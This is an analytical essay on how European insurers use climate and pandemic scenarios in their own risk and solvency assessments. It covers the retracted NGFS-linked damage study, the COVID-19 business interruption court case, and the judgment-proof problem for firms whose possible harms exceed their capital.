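The old function used only average temperature. The new one added temperature variability and several measures of rainfall, but most of the increase came from persistence, meaning how long an economy takes to recover from a climate shock. For example, if warming takes 0.5 per cent off output every year, output after 20 years is only 0.5 per cent lower when the economy recovers each loss within a year, but almost 10 per cent lower when it never recovers any of them.

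The NGFS chose a middle assumption, that effects last up to ten years. A year later, Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025) still called persistence "an unresolved question" in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*. Changing this assumption can multiply the estimated loss several times, and the evidence doesn't settle which assumption is right.

The NGFS made other changes in the same edition, including to its projections of growth and climate policy. It also replaced adverse assumptions about warming and damage with median ones, which should have lowered the losses. The new function alone may therefore have raised losses by more than the table shows.

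Suppose an insurer's premiums would reach €200 million in 2050 without climate change, and would fall in proportion to lost output. Under current climate policies, it would expect premiums of €190 million with the old damage function and €170 million with the new one, even though its customers and the climate are the same in both calculations.

### Uzbekistan and the retraction

On 6 August 2025 *Nature* published a critique by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, who had removed one country at a time from the data and recalculated the results. Only removing Uzbekistan made much difference. In the data, its economy shrank by almost 90 per cent in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90 per cent in 2010. World Bank figures for its growth over the past forty years range from -0.2 to 7.7 per cent. Without Uzbekistan, the estimated loss fell from 19 to 6 per cent in 2050 and from 62 to 23 per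 cent in 2100.

Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and changed how their model controlled for other influences on growth. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives their new mid-century estimate as 17 per cent. Hsiang objected that researchers shouldn't change an experiment to get the answer they want. The new controls may still be an improvement, which peer reviewers will have to judge. But if the estimate can be 6 or 17 per cent depending on how researchers treat one small economy and some background trends, Kotz and his co-authors had no basis for stating it as 19 per cent.

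A second critique concerned the amount of information in the data. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, pointed out that Kotz and his co-authors had split each country into about 20 regions on average and treated these as independent. Regions of one country tend to boom and slump together. In the part of growth that the model could not explain, Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 between them. For a simple average, n regions with a correlation of ρ carry as much information as

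n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, that is about 1.5.

When Schötz corrected for this, the results were no longer statistically significant. The first year in which damage from high emissions could be told apart from damage from low emissions moved from 2049 to after 2100. These data can't separate the estimated harm from chance, but that doesn't mean warming is harmless. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the authors' revision had not solved the problem, because it still ignored links between distant regions of the same economic zone. The authors replied that correlations weaken with distance.

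On 22 August 2025 the NGFS told users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". The revision, which nobody had yet reviewed, did have a limited effect on the central estimate, but it also widened the range of uncertainty, which the notice didn't mention.

*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They will submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). On the same day, NGFS (2025) told users to keep the retraction in mind when applying the scenarios. It promised an updated method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise NGFS.

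The retraction affects only some of the NGFS figures. Most of its emissions pathways and carbon prices, and the flood estimates in its Climate Impact Explorer, did not depend on the study. Insurers can keep results based on those figures, but they should redo any that used the output losses to project customers' incomes or the safety of government bonds.

The retraction also does not show that the true losses are small. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that the institute's own estimates, made from different data, were of the same order of magnitude as the withdrawn ones. That is a loose standard, since 6 and 19 per cent are also of the same order of magnitude. Estimates are also still changing. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a scientific review in which the economic damage from carbon emissions is up to four times previous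 estimates.

### The case that the figures are far too low

The best-known criticism from this side is *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body, and the University of Exeter. It collected results that large British investors had published. One investor expected to lose 0.2 per cent a year in returns under either an orderly or a disorderly transition, but only 0.1 per cent a year in a world at least three degrees warmer. A board that believed these figures would have a financial reason to prefer the hotter world. Over 30 years, a loss of 0.1 per cent a year reduces a portfolio by about 3 per cent.

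Trust and colleagues picked examples that showed this pattern, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. The investors had all warned that they were probably understating physical risk. But a result is of little use to a board that has to ignore it because of the attached warning.

The explanation is that a damage function based on past weather can't include events that haven't happened yet. Ju and colleagues acknowledged that the NGFS function leaves out the effects of rising seas and extremes beyond those already seen. It also leaves out tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet may become irreversible.

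Several such changes could combine. Trust and colleagues noted that about two billion people depend on meltwater from the Himalayas, and that hundreds of millions of them live on low-lying land that the sea may flood. Water shortages, floods and extreme heat could together force many of them to move. A European insurer may have no customers there, but it probably owns shares in companies that do.

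Some economists instead estimate the effect of warming from the difference in income between hot and cold places today. In *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, Keen and colleagues (2021) argued that this comparison shows almost nothing about warming everywhere at once, because regions trade with each other and American farms depend on soils that formed in earlier climates. They were criticising estimates of losses as low as 2.1 per cent of world output for three degrees of warming and 7.9 per cent for six.

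A large percentage loss can also suggest a poorer world than the scenario describes. Before subtracting any damage, the NGFS assumes that world output grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050. A 15 per cent loss would leave about $239 trillion, more than twice the 2015 level. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* criticises even the fifth edition of the scenarios for assuming that strong growth continues despite high warming.

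The NGFS's main figures also rest on median assumptions, so they describe a middling outcome within each scenario. Insurers normally prepare for much worse, since their capital requirement covers a once-in-200-years loss. Trust and colleagues cited an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has an 18 per cent chance of eventually warming the world by more than 4.5°C, compared with a best estimate of 3°C. The two probabilities aren't directly comparable, because the insurers' standard is annual and the warming estimate is one-off, but few insurers would ignore an 18 per cent chance of such severe warming.

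The critics' own numbers are no more certain. Trust and colleagues found three estimates for output in a very hot world in 2100: a loss of 73 per cent, a loss of 18 per cent and continued growth. This spread is strong evidence that nobody knows what will happen, but it doesn't show that the 73 per cent estimate is right. According to Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis*, the actuaries warned in January 2026 that two degrees of warming by 2050 could cut projected output by 25 per cent. That figure must also rest on guesses about chains of events that nobody has observed.

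The 2023 report by Trust and colleagues rested partly on the premise that greenhouse gas levels were in line with RCP8.5, the pathway with the highest emissions. But Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes the scientists who design scenarios for climate models, who now call such high emissions "implausible". EIOPA also used RCP8.5 for the hotter case in its flood example. Lower emissions could still lead to a very hot world. The 2023 report reproduced official estimates that gave even the intermediate pathway a 29 per cent chance of passing three degrees of warming.

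The NGFS also leaves out future adaptation, such as higher flood walls, which would reduce losses, so not all of the omissions make the estimated losses too low. The omitted catastrophes probably matter more than the omitted adaptation for warming of three degrees or more, but this is much less clear for the next ten years.

### The case that the danger to solvency is small

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, told American senators in 2021 that climate change "poses no measurable risk to the financial system". He added that this emperor has no clothes, using the same fairy tale as the actuaries to make the opposite point (Cochrane, in *Testimony of John H. Cochrane to US Senate Committee on Banking*).

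In *The Fallacy of Climate Financial Risk*, Cochrane defined climate as the range of possible weather and the probability of each kind, and risk as the unexpected. By these definitions, a gradual change that everybody can see coming is not a risk. The weather can still surprise people, but he argued that even the largest floods and hurricanes barely affect the financial system. In a further passage of his testimony, quoted in *What do finance academics/professionals think about climate finance?* (Utopia You Are Standing In It, 2021), he explained that serious damage to the system would require banks as a whole to lose so much, so suddenly, that they used up their capital and short-term lenders fled. He thought that climate change could not do this within any period that regulators can plan for. In his view, regulators who demanded climate assessments were forcing firms to write fiction to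 justify climate policies that voters would reject.

Some evidence supports him. French insurers had an average solvency ratio of 170 per cent after their supervisor's five-year scenario. AMICE shared his doubts about horizons beyond ten years.

But Cochrane treats the whole problem as if it were as predictable as the average temperature. Scientists can predict roughly how warm the early 2030s will be, but not whether governments will introduce a high carbon price in 2029 or when investors will start to expect one. Bank of England (2026) staff estimated that in a severe but plausible scenario, a rapid repricing of assets for climate risk could match the market moves in recent episodes of stress. Such a repricing could happen well within a regulator's horizon. The estimate only partly answers Cochrane, though, because insurers generally survived those episodes.

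He was also asking about the whole financial system, while an ORSA covers one company. The small coastal mutual could fail without harming any bank, but its policyholders would still lose their insurer. EIOPA wanted long-term scenarios mainly to inform strategy, so it can accept that a scenario for 2050 is a poor test of whether an insurer is solvent today.

Schmedders and van der Ploeg (2021) replied that Cochrane's side was offering "a counsel of despair". A longer version, IMD's *The reality of climate financial risk*, adds that the stakes are too high to wait for perfect regulation. High stakes may be a good reason to regulate, but they don't make an estimate more accurate.

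### The case against calculating at all

The other two groups disagree about the size of the risk. Chenet, Ryan-Collins and van Lerven, in *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty* (2021), doubted that anyone can measure it. Under radical uncertainty, people don't know the odds and may be unable to list the possible outcomes. Climate change combines uncertain physics with policy, technology and the reactions of billions of people, so more data will not produce a reliable loss distribution. They wanted financial authorities to take precautions without first measuring the risk.

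*Business risk and the emergence of climate analytics* (Fiedler, Pitman and colleagues, 2021) warned companies against using global climate models to assess individual assets. These models divide the world into cells often around 100 kilometres wide. A data provider can convert their results into a flood score for one warehouse, but the added detail comes from further assumptions and local maps, and the score can't be more reliable than the rainfall projection behind it.

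Economic results have the same weakness. Ju and colleagues explained that the NGFS's energy and economic models produce results for large regions, which an algorithm then combines with each country's past trends to estimate national figures. So the figure an insurer looks up for Portugal in 2045 is partly an extrapolation of Portugal's past.

Errors also build up from stage to stage. Suppose an insurer calculates extra flood claims of about €10 million in four stages, from emissions to rainfall, floods and damage, and the result of each stage could easily be half or double the true value. If every error went the same way, the true figure could be as low as about €0.6 million or as high as €160 million. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and a more reasonable range would be €2.5 million to €40 million. An insurer that reported €10.4 million would be implying far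 more precision than its calculation could support.

This position has a practical weakness, because the insurer still has to decide how much reinsurance to buy this year, even if the risk is unknown. If it refuses to estimate a risk, it may end up treating the risk as zero. Precaution avoids this only if someone decides how much to spend on it, and that decision requires at least a rough idea of the possible loss.

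### Explorations and rough answers

The usual reply to all these critics is that scenarios are not forecasts. The NGFS repeated this on the day of the retraction, and in its January 2024 guidance it described the scenarios as a way to explore possible outcomes. The reply works for a scenario's starting assumptions, such as whether governments act in 2030, so it answers much of the objection based on radical uncertainty.

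A climate scenario's results are conditional forecasts. The claim "If current policies continue, output in 2050 will be 15 per cent lower" can be wrong even if governments do exactly as the scenario supposes. The Uzbek data made the estimated effect of warming unreliable in every scenario that used the estimate. The NGFS promised a better method, which it would have had no reason to do if the output losses had been only illustrations.

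EIOPA expects less precision from long-term scenarios. This prevents meaningless decimals, like those of the insurer that reports €10.4 million, but it doesn't correct bias. If a damage function leaves out the worst outcomes, its result still omits them after being rounded from 4.8 to 5 per cent. Lower precision helps only if the insurer shows how wide the uncertainty is, for example by giving its results with both the old and the new NGFS damage functions.

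Supporters of scenarios also say that they are useful because they reveal vulnerabilities. An insurer that finds half its flood exposure in one river valley has learned something useful, whether claims there will rise by 30 or 80 per cent. This is a good answer to Cochrane, because the exposure exists today. The argument is less convincing when the insurer compares one future with another. In the results that Trust and colleagues collected, another large investor expected to lose more than 5 per cent of its portfolio in a disorderly transition and only 2 to 3.5 per cent in a much hotter world. A harsher damage function could reverse that order, and the investor would then have protected itself against the wrong scenario.

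Insurers can easily test whether a conclusion mostly reflects the damage function by tripling or halving the damage. If the conclusion doesn't change, they can probably rely on it.

### Stories and working backwards

A narrative scenario describes a chain of events in words before anyone calculates a loss. Trust and colleagues recommended starting this way and adding models only where they suit the question. For the simple insurer with €120 million of own funds, the story might begin with two wet winters that flood the same towns. Reinsurers double their prices, and the insurer stops covering the worst-hit streets. House prices fall, and a local bank whose bonds the insurer holds reports mortgage losses.

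The insurer can check each link without a forecast for 2050, for example by looking up whether it owns that bank's bonds and how many of its customers live in those towns. The story can include tipping points and chain reactions, which answers the actuaries' main complaint, and the insurer doesn't have to claim to know the odds. But the story can't show how much capital the insurer would need. Cochrane could still call it fiction, and a vivid story may frighten a board more than a more likely but duller one would.

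A reverse scenario starts with an insurer's failure and works back to possible causes. If the insurer's capital requirement is €80 million, a loss of €40 million would reduce its capital to that minimum. It could lose €20 million if its €40 million of carbon-intensive shares halved in value, and another €20 million on its bonds if the extra interest that companies pay rose by two percentage points. Floods and storms could cause the same €40 million loss if they cost €60 million in one year instead of the expected €20 million and reinsurers paid none of it. The board then has to judge whether either could happen, and which warning signs would give it time to act.

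This is the best reply to Cochrane because it begins with solvency. If the board honestly can't find a plausible route to failure within its horizon, he is right about that insurer. The calculation also doesn't need an estimate of world output, so the retraction would not have affected it. But it is better at finding sudden losses than a slow decline in customers. A board can also always call an unwelcome route implausible.

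Trust and colleagues suggested applying the same idea to the whole economy, by assuming that output falls to zero at some temperature. In a later report on the "risk of ruin", the actuaries and the University of Exeter also urged policymakers to consider the point beyond which society can no longer adapt. A simple version is

D = (T / R)ⁿ

where D is the share of output lost, T is the warming, R is the warming at which nothing is left, and n determines how sharply the damage accelerates. With three degrees of warming, the loss would be:

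| Warming at which output reaches zero | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 36% | 13% |
| 6°C | 25% | 6% |

Agreeing on the point of ruin therefore settles surprisingly little about what happens before it. The method does rule out results that show little harm from extreme heat. It also lets a director see and question the two guesses that matter, though it can't determine which guesses are right.

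European insurers will soon have a practical use for the dispute, when they review their earlier scenarios under Article 45a. An insurer that used the fifth NGFS edition can ask when it learned of the retraction, and which of its decisions would have been different with a loss of 5 per cent instead of 15.

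## Did pandemic scenarios prepare insurers for COVID-19?

Pandemic scenarios only partly prepared insurers for COVID-19. Many life insurers had scenarios before 2020 that dealt mainly with a rise in deaths. But much of what insurers lost came from cancelled events and closed businesses, which few scenarios included. Insurers got through 2020 mostly because they held capital against disasters in general.

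Nobody can yet check a climate scenario for 2050 against what happened. Pandemic scenarios allow the closest comparison, because insurers had put figures on this rare event before COVID-19.

### What insurers had modelled

The Solvency II capital formula contains a charge for a sudden rise in deaths, set out in EIOPA's *Life-catastrophe risk sub-module*. An insurer calculates how much of its own funds it would lose if the death rates it assumes for the next twelve months rose at once by 0.15 percentage points. That is 15 extra deaths for every 10,000 customers. The loss is roughly

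0.0015 × capital at risk

where capital at risk is what the insurer would owe if every customer died, minus what it has already set aside for them. With €10 billion of capital at risk, the charge is €15 million. An insurer with 100,000 customers, each covered for €100,000, would reach that figure after 150 extra deaths.

The insurer applies the increase only to policies on which extra deaths cost it money, so it can't subtract what it would save on pensions. The increase is also the same at every age. It more than doubles the risk for a customer with a 0.1 per cent chance of dying that year, but barely changes it for one with a 5 per cent chance. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old than to the young, so the formula probably assumed more deaths than the disease caused among the customers of an insurer that mostly sells life cover to people of working age.

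The formula leaves out all other effects of a pandemic, but insurers could include them in their own scenarios. Estimates of how many insurers had a pandemic scenario vary. InsuranceNewsNet's *Just 16% Of Financial Services Companies See Coronavirus As Severe* (2020) reports a survey by the trade associations LIMRA and LOMA, in which 91 per cent of companies had a pandemic stress scenario and 71 per cent had calculated how higher mortality would affect their main business. Forty per cent used the 1918 influenza pandemic. In South Africa, where insurers also write ORSAs, Jewell and Ahmed (2021), in *When the improbable happens*, found a pandemic test in only three of the 19 pre-COVID-19 reports they examined.

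The surveys covered different companies. LIMRA mainly represents life insurers, for whom a pandemic is an obvious danger. It published its results on 17 March 2020, when some companies may have only just written their scenarios. The South African figure is more useful for judging ORSAs, though it comes from a small sample of 19 reports.

The South African tests were also milder than what followed. They covered higher claims, more deaths and some loss of economic activity, but for only one year. Jewell and Ahmed, of the accounting firm KPMG, found that insurers had often ignored the severe effects of a lockdown on the economy and on people's mental health.

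A company could have a pandemic scenario and still not recognise a pandemic when it came. In the LIMRA survey, 39 per cent of companies expected the coronavirus to resemble the 2003 SARS outbreak, and 26 per cent compared it to a severe flu season. Only 16 per cent thought it could become a severe pandemic with higher mortality than either.

### The right total for the wrong reasons

The reinsurer Swiss Re published a figure for its pandemic risk, so its forecast can be compared with its results. Its *Insurance risk* put the once-in-200-years loss from a "lethal pandemic", the same level that Solvency II uses, at $3.1 billion, up from $2.8 billion a year earlier. The company treated a pandemic as a life and health risk and limited how much of that risk it would accept. Its examples of limits in property and casualty insurance included terrorism and natural catastrophes, but not pandemics.

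COVID-19 cost Swiss Re $3.9 billion in 2020, including money it set aside for claims it expected later. Atlas Magazine's *Swiss Re* (2021) gives the split between its businesses:

| Business | Cost in 2020, $ million | Main sources of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Property and casualty reinsurance | 1,900 | Closed businesses, cancelled or postponed events |
| Life and health reinsurance | 999 | Life and health claims |
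| Corporate Solutions, which insures companies directly | 943 | Cancelled events, closed businesses, unpaid debts |

Another $27 million fell on a smaller life insurance unit.

The total is close to the forecast only by coincidence. Life and health reinsurance lost about a third of the $3.1 billion forecast, and nearly three quarters of the whole cost came from the other two businesses in the table. *Swiss Re falls to net loss for 2020* (Gallin, 2021) reports that reserves for business interruption and for cancelled or postponed events made up around 80 per cent of the loss in property and casualty reinsurance. In Corporate Solutions, Swiss Re (2021) attributed about 40 per cent of the loss to cancelled events and a third to business interruption. Across both businesses, these two kinds of claim came to about $2.2 billion, more than half of the company's pandemic losses that year.

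Corporate Solutions stopped insuring events in 2019, but it still lost almost $380 million on them because it had to honor the policies it had already sold, as liability insurers did with asbestos.

Other insurers of large companies also had heavy pandemic claims. Allianz Commercial (2021) reported €521 million in such claims for 2020, when its total claims and expenses came to 115.5 per cent of premiums. That ratio had already been 112.3 per cent in 2019, so the pandemic worsened existing losses.

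### What a court decided the policies meant

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses when it can't trade. It began as an addition to property insurance, covering for instance a restaurant's lost income after a fire. By 2020 many British policies also covered interruption by an infectious disease nearby, or by an official order that prevented the owner from using the premises. When the government closed pubs, theatres and shops in March 2020, insurers rejected thousands of claims.

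The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, took eight insurers to court in a test case. The judges examined 21 sample policies, but the outcome could affect about 700 types of policy from more than 60 insurers, held by 370,000 customers.

A typical disease clause covered losses from any case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the business. Insurers argued that the local cases had made no difference, because cases elsewhere would have led the government to close the whole country anyway. That argument would have applied to almost any business, so the cover would have paid very little in a national epidemic. The UK Supreme Court rejected it on 15 January 2021 in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others*, ruling that every case that had occurred by the date of a government measure was an equally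 effective cause of it. A business therefore needed to show only one case within the radius set in its policy.

The judges also had to decide how much income an insurer should replace. Suppose a restaurant would normally have earned £100,000 during the closure. Had the government let it stay open, frightened customers would have stayed away and it would have earned only £30,000. If its policy covered the closure:

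- On the insurers' reading, the closure cost the restaurant £30,000 and the pandemic caused the rest of the loss, so they owed £30,000.
- On the judges' reading, the missing customers and the closure had the same origin, so the insurer owed the full £100,000.

The insurer could still deduct losses caused by unrelated events. In the main judgment, Hamblen and Leggatt (2021) gave the example of a star chef who was already due to leave. If his departure would have cost the restaurant £10,000, the insurer would deduct that amount and pay £90,000.

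The insurers could cite a 2010 English ruling about a New Orleans hotel damaged by a hurricane. The court decided that the hotel's policy did not cover income it would have lost anyway because the surrounding city was devastated. Hamblen was the judge in that case, and Leggatt was one of the arbitrators whose decision he upheld. In 2021 both concluded that the ruling was wrong, and the Supreme Court overruled it. A careful risk manager who relied on the law as it stood in 2019 would have underestimated the claims.

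Some of the policy wording was unsuited to a pandemic. The clauses for calculating a loss still referred to "damage", a term from property insurance, although a virus doesn't damage buildings. Under the judgment, if a policy did not exclude losses from a pandemic, the insurer also couldn't reduce a valid claim because of the pandemic's other effects.

By October 2022 insurers had paid £1.5 billion to over 36,000 small businesses as a direct result of the case, according to the FCA. That is about £40,000 each. The FCA's review, *Claims handling lessons learned from business interruption insurance* (2022), found that claims staff at some firms could not easily access policy wordings. Such firms would also have struggled to calculate their exposure before the pandemic.

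Without having to predict a national lockdown or the judgment, which would be unfair to expect, an insurer could have supposed that the authorities closed every restaurant for three months. It could then have counted its restaurant policies and worked out the cost under each plausible reading of the wording. Gallin's account of Swiss Re's losses supports this, because much of the business interruption cover was "affirmative", meaning that the policies expressly provided it. The insurers had sold this cover deliberately, but they probably hadn't added up what they would owe if every customer claimed at once, which never happens with fires in separate restaurants.

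### Losses on both sides of the balance sheet

The pandemic affected insurers' investments before most of the claims came in. Early on, Swiss Re's chief financial officer, John Dacey, said the main effect on the industry so far was "on the asset side of the balance sheet", according to Intelligent Insurer. Share prices had fallen, and investors were demanding higher interest rates to lend to companies.

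An insurer can survive either kind of loss and still fail when they coincide. Take the simple insurer with own funds of €120 million and a capital requirement of €80 million. Suppose its €40 million of shares fall by 45 per cent, and spreads on its €200 million of bonds rise by one percentage point. It loses €28 million. Suppose also that closures and cancelled events cost it €20 million in claims:

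| What happens | Own funds left, € million | Solvency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Market fall only | 92 | 115% |
| Extra claims only | 100 | 125% |
| Both | 72 | 90% |

The insurer passes both separate tests and breaches its capital requirement in the combined one. (This again keeps the requirement fixed at €80 million.)

Many insurers test risks separately. When BaFin reviewed German ORSA reports, it found that insurers very often stressed single factors such as share prices or interest rates, but rarely combined market risks with underwriting risks. They only occasionally ran reverse stress tests, which might have led them to consider the two together.

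### Why insurers survived

Swiss Re lost $878 million in 2020, its first annual loss since the 2008 financial crisis (Insurance Journal, 2021). It still proposed the same dividend as the year before. Its capital explains this better than the pandemic scenario does. Swiss Re estimated that a severe Atlantic hurricane could cost it $6.4 billion, well above what COVID-19 cost it in 2020, and capital held for hurricane losses can also pay claims for cancelled events.

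The sector as a whole also remained solvent. In 2021 EIOPA tested large European insurers against a further shock like COVID-19. The test assumed a 45 per cent fall in share prices, company insolvencies, higher mortality and policy cancellations. Intelligent Insurer (2021) reported that all but a handful stayed above the regulatory minimum, though EIOPA warned that some might be relying too heavily on regulatory concessions that will end within a decade. In South Africa, more than half of the insurers that quantified a pandemic scenario after the outbreak expected to fall below their own capital targets, but only one expected to breach the legal minimum.

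Planning may have helped as well. Dacey said Swiss Re had entered 2020 with cautious investments and bought protection against falling markets as the pandemic began. A company that had rehearsed a pandemic might buy such protection sooner than one that hadn't. But Dacey was reassuring investors, and an insurer can hedge the shares it holds without having written a pandemic scenario.

Governments and central banks also spent heavily to support the economy, so insurers' survival is only partly evidence of their own strength. If states had been unable to afford this support, many more companies might have failed, causing insurers larger losses on bonds and credit insurance.

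### What EIOPA asked for afterwards

EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021) told national supervisors to expect insurers with material exposure to use scenarios of several degrees of severity, and most to look at least three years ahead. EIOPA mentioned claims for business interruption, travel, cancelled events and medical malpractice, and lawsuits over what policies cover. It wanted insurers to consider the possible effects of state support, how customers might behave and whether their planned remedies would still be available in a crisis. If the ORSA revealed doubts about cover, insurers should consider clarifying their contracts.

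This list is much better than a rise in mortality alone, but EIOPA adopted it on 16 June 2021, five months after the Supreme Court's judgment. Insurers had by then learned about these risks from their own losses, and when EIOPA published the statement in July, it expected that most of them had already included such a scenario. However, EIOPA said that the recommendations could be adapted to similar situations, and from 2027 every insurer under Solvency II must consider pandemics in its ORSA.

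Insurance Europe's *No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021) argued that existing rules already covered most of this. The federation said the pandemic was not a new risk but affected risks that insurers already had. That is true, but insurers had assessed falling share prices, business interruption and mortality without asking what single event could cause all of them in the same month. A risk register with a separate line for each will not prompt insurers to ask this.

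### How much one pandemic can prove

The outcome is weak evidence of whether the mortality estimates were right. A loss with a one-in-200 chance each year has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring at least once in twenty years. Swiss Re's life and health loss in 2020 was a third of its once-in-200-years estimate, and a loss of that size could have occurred whether the estimate was too high, too low or correct.

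It also does not show how much the scenarios helped. That would require comparing insurers that had pandemic scenarios with similar insurers that had none, and the three in Jewell and Ahmed's sample are far too few.

However, a single event can prove that a scenario left something out. After March 2020, no insurer could doubt that a government might close most of an economy, or that the same order might trigger thousands of policies. The evidence of these omissions is the stronger part of the evidence, and it suggests that insurers should worry less about whether a scenario assumes the right number of deaths and more about which of their contracts and investments it leaves out.

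Insurers could learn this too literally. South African insurers' later scenarios included unemployment, fraud and rioting, much of which they had just lived through or feared. The next pandemic might bring few closures and kill mostly people of working age, a group the 1918 influenza hit unusually hard. An insurer that had replaced its old mortality scenario with a replay of 2020 would be worse prepared for such a pandemic than before.

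The court case matters directly for climate scenarios, because the 2010 ruling that the Supreme Court overruled was about a hurricane in New Orleans. Suppose a flood damages an insured hotel and empties the town around it, so that the hotel would have lost most of its guests even if it had stayed dry. Under the 2010 ruling, an insurer could have excluded the income lost from those guests. Now, under a similar policy governed by English law, it probably has to pay for that income. A flood model that multiplies the depth of the water by the value of the buildings would leave out this loss.

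## Can an assessment of risks to the firm reveal harm the firm causes?

An assessment of risks to a firm reveals the harm the firm causes only where someone is likely to make it pay for that harm. In the ORSA, an insurer looks for threats to its own business. If it insures a coal mine, it considers whether the mine might burn down or close, but it has no reason to consider how the coal harms people it doesn't insure.

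### Insuring a coal-fired power station

Suppose an insurer makes a profit of €2 million a year from covering a power station against fire and breakdown. The station emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If each tonne does €100 of harm, the station does €500 million of harm a year, nearly all of it to strangers. If the insurer bears 0.1 per cent of the world's losses from warming, through higher flood and storm claims, its share is €0.5 million, so the policy is still profitable. Most of those claims will come decades later, when the insurer can charge more for flood cover.

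The insurer's analysis of physical risk would look almost the same if it had never insured coal, because warming depends on everyone's emissions. Two insurers that cover similar houses on the same flood plain should report similar flood risks, even if one also covers half of Europe's coal plants.

The insurer's share of the blame for the €500 million is debatable. The operator burns the coal, and refusing cover changes nothing if another insurer would offer the same, though banks might stop lending to the station if no insurer would. An insurer can complete its ORSA without considering any of this. An insurer that wanted only to limit its own transition losses would even do best if climate policy failed.

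### When the harm comes back

The climate risks that EIOPA described in 2021 include four routes by which harm to others can return to the firm:

| Route | The firm pays when | Others bear the harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Victims can trace their losses to the firm and a court holds it liable | Many firms contributed, or the victims can't afford to sue |
| Regulation | The government taxes or bans the activity while the firm still depends on it | The government doesn't act, or the firm leaves the business first |
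| Reputation | Customers, staff or investors know about the harm and care about it | Customers mainly want the cheapest cover |
| Lost markets | The firm did much of the damage to its own market | Thousands of firms each did a little |

Asbestos harmed workers long before it cost insurers billions. An insurer that looked only three years ahead would have missed the claims. The longer horizon of a climate scenario therefore brings some harm to others into the ORSA, but the insurer counts that harm only as far as it expects to pay for it. If it thinks a climate lawsuit has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, it will count about 1 per cent of the damages.

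The prospect of losing markets gives a single insurer the weakest incentive to act, although lost markets may be the largest danger to insurers as a group. An insurer that gives up its coal business loses all the profit from it but receives only a tiny share of the benefit.

### A firm can lose only what it has

Even if courts made every firm liable for all the harm it caused, some firms could not pay. Take a firm with €10 billion of capital, which might run chemical plants or train frontier AI models. Each year it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing €1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm to society is

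0.001 × €1,000 billion = €1 billion a year.

The firm can't lose more than its capital, so its own expected loss is

0.001 × €10 billion = €10 million a year.

Even an honest and accurate assessment of risks to the firm would therefore count only 1 per cent of the expected harm. The firm's figure would be the same €10 million if the accident did only €10 billion of harm. A reverse stress test would identify the accident, because the accident would ruin the firm, but the firm would have no reason to work out what happens to others after its own capital has gone. If the firm were an insurer, the accident by itself would add nothing to its Solvency Capital Requirement, because the requirement covers losses up to the once-in-200-years level and the accident has a one-in-1,000 chance.

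The gap affects how much the firm spends on safety. Suppose every €4 million a year halves the remaining chance of an accident:

| Yearly safety spending | Chance of the accident | Expected harm to society | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | €1,000 million | €10 million |
| €4 million | 0.05% | €500 million | €5 million |
| €8 million | 0.025% | €250 million | €2.5 million |
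| €28 million | 0.0008% | €7.8 million | €0.08 million |

The first €4 million saves the firm €5 million, but the next €4 million would save it only €2.5 million, so a firm that cares only about its own money stops at €4 million. For society, spending is worthwhile up to €28 million. The extra €24 million a year would prevent about €492 million of expected harm.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment can't take money that a firm doesn't have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled it with four quantities: the cost of care x, the probability of an accident p(x), the harm L and the firm's assets y. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

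x + p(x)L.

When its assets are smaller than the harm, a firm that is neutral about risk minimises

x + p(x)y.

The second formula no longer contains L, so the firm has no reason to be more careful if it learns that the harm would be ten times larger.

Shavell pointed out that such firms also take up activities they should avoid. His example was an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, if the firm with €10 billion of capital earns €100 million a year from its dangerous business, it will continue even though the expected harm is ten times its profit. If it spent €28 million on safety, the business would be worthwhile for everyone.

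The problem is smaller when the firm is liable only for negligence, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts treated €28 million of safety spending as proper care, a firm with capital of more than about €256 billion, or about a quarter of the possible harm, would find it cheapest to comply. But a firm with €10 billion would still do better by spending €4 million and accepting an expected loss of €5 million.

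Few such firms would choose to buy enough liability insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be €1 billion a year, and 99 per cent of it would pay for losses the firm would never bear. Governments can require firms to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such rules can improve firms' decisions but may keep out poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance can also reduce safety if the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is.

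Insurers couldn't pay for the largest harms either. According to Insurance Europe's *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on criteria for selecting insurers* (2024), European insurers pay out over €1,000 billion a year. That one accident would cost about as much as a year of their other claims.

Firms that can't fully compensate their victims do not always take too little care. Money spent on safety is no longer available to victims, so a firm close to ruin may spend too much on it, partly at their expense. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* confirms that this can happen under certain conditions, though never where precautions only make an accident less severe. With a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, this effect would be negligible. Managers may also spend more on safety because they don't want to hurt anyone, but that motive would not appear in the expected loss.

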